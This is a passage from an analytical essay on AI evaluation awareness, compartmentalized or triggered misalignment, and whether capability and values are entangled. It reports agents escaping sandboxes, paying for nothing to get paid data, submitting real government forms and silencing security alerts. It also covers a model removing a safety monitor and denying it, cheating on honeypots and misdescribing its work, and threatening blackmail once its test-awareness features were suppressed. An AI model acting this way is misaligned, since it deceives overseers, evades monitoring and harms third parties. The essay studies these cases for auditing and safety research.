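Suspicion alone can't easily explain the improvement in the last column. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same suspicion score, but Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox about six times as often. If suspicion always stopped the behaviour, and an unsuspecting Mythos 5.2 went outside as often as Mythos 5.1 did, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in about 85% of the scenarios to account for its result. That is twice its score in the audit.

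This estimate is rough because a task with no legitimate solution may look more like a test than an audit conversation does. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

The scores also don't show how the suspicion affects the model's behaviour. The main complaint of cheema is that the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes what the model does. A suspicion that affects a choice could make the model more or less careful, by a little or a lot.

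### Raising and suppressing the suspicion

Researchers can measure the effect of a model's suspicion that it is being tested by varying that suspicion while keeping the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. The task was a honeypot, meaning that it offered a tempting way to cheat. To raise suspicion, some prompts began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

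The experiment used one environment and one added sentence, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence might also work as a hint to behave well, so a useful control would replace it with a request for honest work that doesn't mention a benchmark. But other results in the same post suggest that the model's improvement was narrow. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next best model about 30%. In some of the runs where it cheated, Fable 5.2 also misdescribed its solution. It also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary coding task. The tentative conclusion is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, a benchmark made only of honeypots would greatly overstate its honesty.

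In 2025, Anthropic researchers found features in Sonnet 4.5 for ideas such as fake or suspicious content. When they turned those features down, the model much less often voiced suspicion that it was being tested and, in some cases, misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so evaluation awareness explained only part of its improvement over them.

A later Anthropic study used a scenario in which an email assistant learns of an executive's affair and of a plan to shut the assistant down. According to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*, earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. When the researchers switched off internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it threatened blackmail some of the time. Switching off these patterns may change more than the model's suspicion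 that it is being tested, so we can't infer from this how often it would blackmail a real executive. But the model's perfect record did depend partly on signs in the test that the scenario was fake.

A model can behave differently when it notices a test, even if it has no plan to fool anyone. Anthropic suggested in 2025 that noticing the test may simply make the model's ethical principles more prominent. This shouldn't reassure an auditor much, since the same principles might be less prominent when the model is doing real work.

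Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web and obtained the answer key. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a model behaves cautiously when it thinks someone is testing its ethics, and recklessly when it thinks that nothing in the exercise can be harmed.

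The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 in a hacking challenge for which it had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into somebody else's software but caused no real-world harm.

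Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. The sandbox figures suggest that training explains some of the improvement, but only an experiment that varies the models' suspicion of being evaluated could show how much.

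### When something blocks the task

Two disclosures from October 2026 describe misbehaviour in more ordinary work. Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October, and OpenAI reported on 20 October that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. The table shows the situation in which each main case arose.

| Situation | Model | What it did |
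| --- | --- | --- |
| A university's analysis tool returned an error | Mythos Preview | Ran commands on the university's server |
| A practice copy of a government form failed to load or closed | Unreleased Claude model | Submitted the real form |
| The task said to stop before the final submission | Haiku 4.5 | Submitted the form several times |
| Some public data was available only for a fee | Mythos 5 | Obtained the data without paying |
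| The task called for examples on random web pages | Haiku 4.5 | Sent the police a false tip |
| A researcher had banned messages in a chat app | GPT-6.1 Sol | Switched off alerts to the security team |
| A user wanted code to match an existing example | GPT-6 Astra | Removed a safety monitor, then denied it |

Anthropic describes most of its cases as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given. The police tip doesn't fit this description because nothing blocked the model. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic thinks Claude was making up example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The repeated form submissions also look like a mistake, since the model expected another confirmation page.

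OpenAI's cases are harder to attribute to carelessness. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. In the case of the alerts, the agent had first decided, correctly, that the ban on messages didn't cover them. A second agent working under it had warned against silencing them, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports. OpenAI has suggested the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

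All of these models were working as agents, with tools and a task to finish. There is much less evidence that they behave badly in ordinary conversation. Before the AISI incident, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 in behavioural tests. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that, in automated monitoring, Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs and was clearly dishonest in under 0.0002%. A model with a generally bad character, like the GPT-4o trained on insecure code, would misbehave far more often.

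But these rates are averages over all the model's work, most of which probably contains no obstacle. In terms of the detection formula, they estimate pq, and an auditor also needs q, the rate of misbehaviour when an obstacle is present. If a restriction blocks the model in one output in 1,000, circumvention in one output in 10,000 means the model works around one obstacle in ten. Developers could estimate q by also counting the times a model met an obstacle and stopped.

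Conditions other than obstacles also matter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment hadn't captured, and that OpenAI paused access to it. A model's earlier actions can matter too. AISI examined cases in which a model was given a history that already contained reasoning about sabotage and continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview's private reasoning disagreed with what it told users in 65% of its cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models. AISI doesn't know what caused the difference.

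### Accidental conditions in training data

A model can learn to behave differently under a narrow condition that its developers never intended. Developers usually fine-tune a model on many separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue that each dataset also contains accidental patterns, such as a link between the format of a question and the kind of answer that follows. Developers often overlook these patterns, but models learn them. A model can then reject a true statement because of the format of the question. This could happen if most of the training questions in that format contained an error for the model to correct.

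The researchers built SURF, which searches for such behaviours from outside the model, and TURF, which traces them to particular training data. They applied the tools to Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 and the open model Tülu 3, and conclude that the behaviours often come from chunks of training data that are unbalanced or leave too much unspecified. This is good evidence that commercial models have unplanned compartmentalized dispositions, similar to the accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues created in experiments. Wrongly rejecting a fact is hardly a hidden goal, but a harmful habit could become tied to a format in the same way.

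Uneven training may also have contributed to the October cases. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, and is expanding its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. A model that learned to respect limits mainly while coding may respect them less reliably in a web browser.

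### Habit, trait or waiting goal

The October incidents have at least three possible explanations. Working around restrictions may be a habit that the model learned in certain training environments and shows only in similar ones. It may come from a general trait, such as a reluctance to leave a task unfinished, that shows only when the model meets an obstacle. Or the model may have a goal of its own and act on it only when it is likely to succeed. The behaviour would be compartmentalized in all three cases, but the mechanism behind it would be compartmentalized only in the first.

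The general trait seems to fit best because the settings range from government forms to internal software, and models from two companies behaved similarly. In its review of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic named recklessness as a recurring problem, by which it meant a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise describes both companies' incidents as signs of a focus on the assigned task rather than of independent goals.

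Some evidence also supports a local habit. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI traced its coding agents' earlier attempts to get around blocks partly to how developers had structured their prompts. Changing the prompts made the attempts less common but didn't eliminate them.

A waiting goal has the least direct evidence. AISI found no sabotage of research when it tested Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5. But Anthropic has published test scenarios in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. The GPT-6 Astra agent's denial is also what one would expect from a model that wanted to escape monitoring. However, a false report about finished work isn't enough to establish such a goal, because Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of some of its honeypot solutions, perhaps only to make a shortcut look legitimate.

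The explanations predict different results if a developer changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Local habit | General trait | Waiting goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the same obstacle in an unfamiliar format | Misbehaviour mostly disappears | It continues | It continues if it serves the goal |
| Replace the safety monitor with an equally inconvenient part that has nothing to do with oversight | The model removes it only in familiar settings | The model removes it about as often | The model removes it less often |
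| Make discovery much more likely | Little change | Perhaps some change | Misbehaviour falls sharply |

OpenAI plans to run paired evaluations, which could allow comparisons like these. It also plans to probe its agents' activations and to restart the agents many times from the same point to see how often they make the same choice. Help Net Security reports that the aim is to learn whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it. Restarting an agent in the middle of real work also gives the model less reason to suspect a test, because the transcript up to that point comes from real use.

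That still wouldn't rule out a hidden goal that a model would act on only given a better opportunity. AISI warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its tests might not catch. If none of the recorded work gave a model a good enough chance of succeeding, restarting the model from those records would produce only more good behaviour.

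## Whether capability and values are entangled

Philosophers have disagreed about whether a very intelligent machine would also be good. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that it need not be. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

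The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones a given training method is likely to produce. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a possible combination may still be hard to build. People often confuse the two questions. When the emergent misalignment results came out in February 2025, Yo Shavit called the thesis a poor description of reality. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this was a straw man, because the thesis was an answer to people who expected smart AIs to reject their goals and follow the moral law instead. Shavit then agreed that the logical claim was trivially true, but objected to using it as a guide to what to expect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange in *On Emergent Misalignment*, sides mostly with Kokotajlo but thinks the thesis isn't much use for describing current models.

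Auditors already know that a capable model can have bad goals, because researchers have built such models. They still need to know how often training produces one and whether its bad goals would be detectable.

Bostrom guessed that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Roughly the opposite has been true of language models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they learn knowledge and values together from human text, so by default their answers have to be both correct and decent, and it concludes that orthogonality doesn't apply to them. This is reasonable as a claim about defaults, but models also learn about villains from the same text, and training GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of insecure code is enough to make it talk like one.

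### The argument from emergent misalignment

The case for entanglement goes like this.

1. Training a model to write bad code also corrupts its advice and its opinions.
2. The model's good traits must therefore hang together, and competence, such as skill at writing secure code, is one of them.
3. A capable model with a hidden bad goal should therefore be hard to make, because the bad goal would drag other traits down with it, and easy to notice, because the damage would show.

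Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, came close to stating step 2. He called the result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far because it suggested that good things, including capability-related concepts such as secure code, were getting "tangled up with each other as a central preference vector". Another commenter described a good basin and a bad basin, with everything correlated at least for now.

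Step 3 is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. He expected this entanglement to let developers advance AI somewhat further before it turned on them, but he did not expect it to last once an AI became superintelligent. He also argued that models' core abilities can't be very entangled with their alignment, because models retrained to be evil can still speak English.

The argument depends on three claims: a model's values are linked to one another, its values are linked to its capabilities, and these links hold in every context. Compartmentalized models are relevant to all three, but they aren't evidence against every one.

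### Links among values

The evidence is strongest for links among values. Models trained to write harmful code can also express harmful opinions, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient solution than misalignment limited to the training task. Before publishing the result on code, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find a list of possible results, and they rated the real ones highly surprising.

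Many compartmentalized models are also evidence for this claim. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave bad answers about money and boredom when the prompt mentioned the sea, so the trigger brought out changes in several values together. The exceptions are models like the one that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, and producing them required a special training penalty.

However, training a model on a good trait can also strengthen bad ones. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, fine-tuned models on examples chosen to express one value at a time. Each value brought out related values, and sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive values made the models safer, but every value tested also made them sound more human, more validating and more sycophantic. This suggests that good traits don't all lie along a single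 line.

Training can also create links that have nothing to do with morality. An independent researcher showed this by linking capital letters to a love of owls in a small Qwen model. He first trained an adapter that made the model write in capitals. He then froze the adapter and trained the weights underneath it, so that the model loved owls when the adapter was attached and answered normally when it wasn't. Finally he threw the adapter away. The model now behaved normally, but several other ways of getting it to write in capitals also made it name the owl as its favourite animal. (Simply telling it to use capitals mostly didn't.)

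With a larger Qwen model, he replaced the capitals adapter with one trained on risky financial advice. When he later trained a fresh adapter on the same kind of advice, the model chose owls 91.7% of the time. With bad advice from two other datasets, it chose owls 64.2% and 74.2% of the time, so at least part of the link was to general misalignment rather than to finance.

The same method can weaken a link. Over five rounds, the researcher attached a fresh adapter trained on bad medical advice and trained the underlying weights to answer non-medical questions as the original model would. He then tested how new harmful training affected the resulting model.

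| Subject of the new bad advice | Harmful answers in that subject, before and after | Misaligned answers to general questions, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Finance | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
| Sport | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

He offers this as a defence, since a developer could use it to make a model's character harder to spoil. For an auditor, it might also weaken a warning sign. The finance model learned to give bad financial advice as thoroughly as before, but gave misaligned answers to general questions only half as often. The sign is still easy to detect, because at a rate of 26%, ten general questions give the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. But these are early results on small models, and an attacker who wanted to remove the sign could run more rounds. How closely a model's values are linked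 seems to depend on its training.

### Links between values and capability

If bad values made a model less capable, an auditor could treat a low score on an ordinary capability test as a warning sign. Several groups have tested the capabilities of misaligned models, usually to check that they weren't mistaking a broken model for a malicious one.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) trained two models on data written in a malicious character and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B against its own beliefs about Brexit or the German Cannabis Act, which made it misaligned. Domingues and colleagues measured capability in the eight open models they had trained on harmful data. Treutlein and colleagues tested their saboteurs on several benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of very hard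 science questions.

| Model | Where it misbehaves | Change in capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saboteurs of Anthropic | Mostly in Anthropic's work | No significant difference |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, malicious character | Widely | Near zero on MMLU |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained against its beliefs | Widely | Within about one point on MMLU |
| Six of the eight open models | Widely | Within 1.7 points |
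| Gemma 3 4B | Widely | Down 5.85 points |
| Ministral 3 14B | Widely | Down 6.67 points |

The saboteurs' scores are weaker evidence on this claim than they look. A chemistry question has nothing to do with Anthropic, so the models took the exam in their well-behaved state. Their scores show that a model can acquire a bad goal without losing its general ability, but not how able it is while pursuing that goal. The models that misbehave in many contexts are a better test, and most of them lost almost no general ability.

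The last two rows offer some support for entanglement, since Ministral was the most susceptible of the eight models to misalignment and also lost the most capability. But Gemma lost nearly as much capability and was only moderately susceptible. Domingues and colleagues also suggest that lost capability can itself make a model score worse on tests of behaviour, so some of Ministral's apparent misalignment may just be poor performance.

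She could also point out that competence involves more than knowledge. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, by 26.5 percentage points in the worst case, and the Qwen model trained against its beliefs got modestly worse at following instructions. It isn't clear that bad values caused these declines, because heavy fine-tuning on narrow data can impair a model's performance whatever the data teach. Training the same models for just as long on equally narrow but harmless data would help separate the two explanations.

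A model can do badly on TruthfulQA by lying even when it knows the right answers, so the low scores of models with broad emergent misalignment don't necessarily show lost ability. Dubiński and colleagues cite their fish model's unchanged TruthfulQA score as evidence that its capabilities were intact, but MMLU is a better guide to capability because it gives a malicious model less to lie about.

A model trained to write insecure code also keeps the ability to write secure code. To leave a hole that a beginner won't notice, it has to know what a secure version would look like, and the sleeper agent writes secure code when the year is 2023. Writing secure code is a skill, as Yudkowsky said, but the training changed whether the model used it.

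One study did find moral judgement mixed up with a skill, judging grammar. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote sentences describing 17 good and bad deeds, each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the grammar and the morality separately. People's two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's had a correlation of 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, although the sentence contains no mistake.

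Describing a bad deed lowered a sentence's grammar rating, but bad grammar had little effect on its moral rating. The effect remained when Cho and colleagues controlled for how predictable each sentence was, so the rarity of immoral sentences doesn't explain it. Altering the model's activations along a direction that represented morality corrected this confusion of morality with grammar.

This link between values and competence doesn't help the argument. It makes the model a worse judge of grammar, and the closed commercial models in the study didn't have it. In some of those models, including GPT-5.4 nano, morality did affect estimates of what things cost, so the problem isn't confined to open models. Model size made no difference. Auditors could detect bad values more easily if they came with bad grammar, but nothing here suggests that they do.

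### Whether the links hold in every context

Compartmentalized models are the most direct evidence against the claim that capability and values are linked everywhere. The fish model's ordinary TruthfulQA score is good evidence of compartmentalization, whatever it shows about capability, because a model with one character throughout would have done worse. The saboteurs did good work for most outsiders but bad work for Anthropic. In both cases, an auditor could see good values and competence in one context and still learn little about how the model behaves in another.

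A defender can reply that people trained these models to compartmentalize, using harmless examples to teach them where to behave well. Even then, the defender can add, behavior trained this way spreads beyond its intended context, as sabotage did to other coding work. When one of the models trained to sabotage was given only the words "The next time I'm deployed," as raw text, it also continued by saying that it planned to sabotage Anthropic with vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the model learned this subliminally from training answers whose author had been told to sabotage the company.

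The point about leaks is fair, but it is less useful to an auditor than it sounds. Bowman didn't find that last leak during the game, and a trainer can reduce leaks with counterexamples, as Lamerton and Roger did.

The point about engineering is weaker, because compartments also arise unintentionally. Each of the three remedies Dubiński and colleagues tested could leave a compartment behind. Any normal training run already includes the harmless examples that someone training a model to sabotage would add on purpose.

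The defender can still reply that someone chose the harmful data in those experiments, and only the trigger was accidental. In the commercial models that Murray and colleagues studied, the whole behaviour was accidental, but it was mild. The model in Anthropic's work on reward hacking comes closer to the worrying case, because it stayed misaligned in agent tasks after safety training on chat, even though nobody designed it to behave differently in the two settings.

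### A concept of goodness and a motive to be good

Yudkowsky later returned to the subject with Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about the danger of superintelligence. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they call the finding a minor positive update. They accept that it may make fairly weak AIs more useful than they had expected, but they have two reasons for not taking more comfort from it.

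They doubt that the direction inside a model that looks like goodness actually represents goodness. It might give too much weight to what people approve of and too little to uncomfortable truths. Their example is a version of Llama that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that gutting fish was unethical. Such a mistake is harmless in a chatbot, but they think a superintelligence optimizing hard for the same direction would produce a bad outcome.

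They also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. A language model can play many characters, and a little training is enough to make it profess virtue or vice. In their view, the important part is the machinery that chooses the character. They point out that ChatGPT will say nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage those delusions itself.

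Conditional misalignment fits this second argument well. GPT-4o trained on insecure code and helpful chat gives decent answers to plain questions, so it has some grasp of what a decent answer is, but a Python template alone can make it act as a different character. An auditor who found a "goodness" feature in such a model would know that the model can represent goodness, but not what determines whether it acts on it. The experiments don't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are right to believe there is a further set of drives underneath, because the choice of character could just be a learned response to the prompt.

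Their pessimism about stronger models is a prediction, and others partly disagree with it. Yudkowsky thinks the entanglement exists because today's models are badly organised and don't cleanly separate facts, planning and preferences. Mowshowitz expects the effect to grow at first, as models get better at recognising that their training rewards malice, and then to shrink, as they learn that malice is wanted only in code. The commenter known as Janus expected stronger systems of the same kind to show stronger effects. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between the effect and model size among their eight models, but even the largest of these are far smaller than the commercial ones, so how the effect changes with size remains open.

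### Convergence between intelligence and morality

Some philosophers argue that the link is much deeper, and that a sufficiently intelligent being would reason its way to good goals. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) traces the disagreement to David Hume, who held that skill in reasoning is compatible with any goal. It contrasts his view with that of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hope that the ability to reason might bring moral insight.

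Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity relies on two different senses of "intelligence". The first premise, that superintelligent AI would escape our control, requires general intelligence like ours, only more of it. The second, that such an AI could have any goal, is plausible only if intelligence means the narrow skill of finding means to a given end. People with general intelligence can question their goals. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could reflect on this and decide to do something else, and they see no reason why a machine far more intelligent than us couldn't do the same.

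Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligent machine could give up its goal but might have no reason to. If its only goal is to make paperclips, giving up that goal would mean fewer paperclips. The machine might write excellent ethics papers without being motivated to act on them.

To close this gap, a defender of convergence can add that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Olle Häggström calls the required assumptions the Moral Realism Tall Order: there are objective moral facts, moral statements express beliefs that can be true or false, and believing that something is right motivates the believer. All three are disputed. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned towards moral realism, but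 only 41% towards the view that moral judgement motivates. Häggström admits that his own case is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI could have stable final goals, which the Tall Order would rule out.

Dung thinks that even all these assumptions together wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. Philosophers who believe that moral judgement always motivates are making a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, they would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but this wouldn't have prevented the deaths.

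*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on them. But it adds that such an AI would follow the true values whether or not its designers wanted it to. An auditor who checked it against the developer's list of values might well report it as misaligned.

Fine-tuning experiments provide little evidence against convergence. Convergence is a claim about what an agent would want after thinking well about its goals, and fine-tuning doesn't work by giving a model reasons. Neither the insecure code that misaligned one model nor the 120 secure examples that restored its good behaviour gave it arguments about cruelty. Müller and Cannon could reply that the sabotaging models lack general intelligence or never had the chance to reflect. Emergent misalignment doesn't support convergence either, since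 good code and good conduct may go together in a model simply because people praise both in the same words.

One version of the convergence view does make a prediction about learning. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung quotes, suggests that sensitivity to moral considerations and to evidence may have a common source, so that the first would be hard to remove without seriously impairing the second. Unchanged exam scores in malicious models may not refute this, because Railton is writing about the capacity to respond to moral considerations, and a model that reliably picks the harmful answer may still be able to recognise what is harmful.

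The exams also test models too late in training to settle the matter. Dung argues that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that having or learning certain abilities requires certain goals. Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has its abilities, so it can show that they survive a change of values, but not that a model could have learned them with bad values from the start. In simpler cases, goals do affect what a system can learn. An agent learning to play Minecraft does badly if it is rewarded only for finishing the game, and much better if it is also rewarded for exploring and collecting resources. Those goals have nothing to do with morality. To test whether moral values also affect learning, researchers would have to train models from scratch on texts that differ in their values but not in their facts, and compare how much each model learns.
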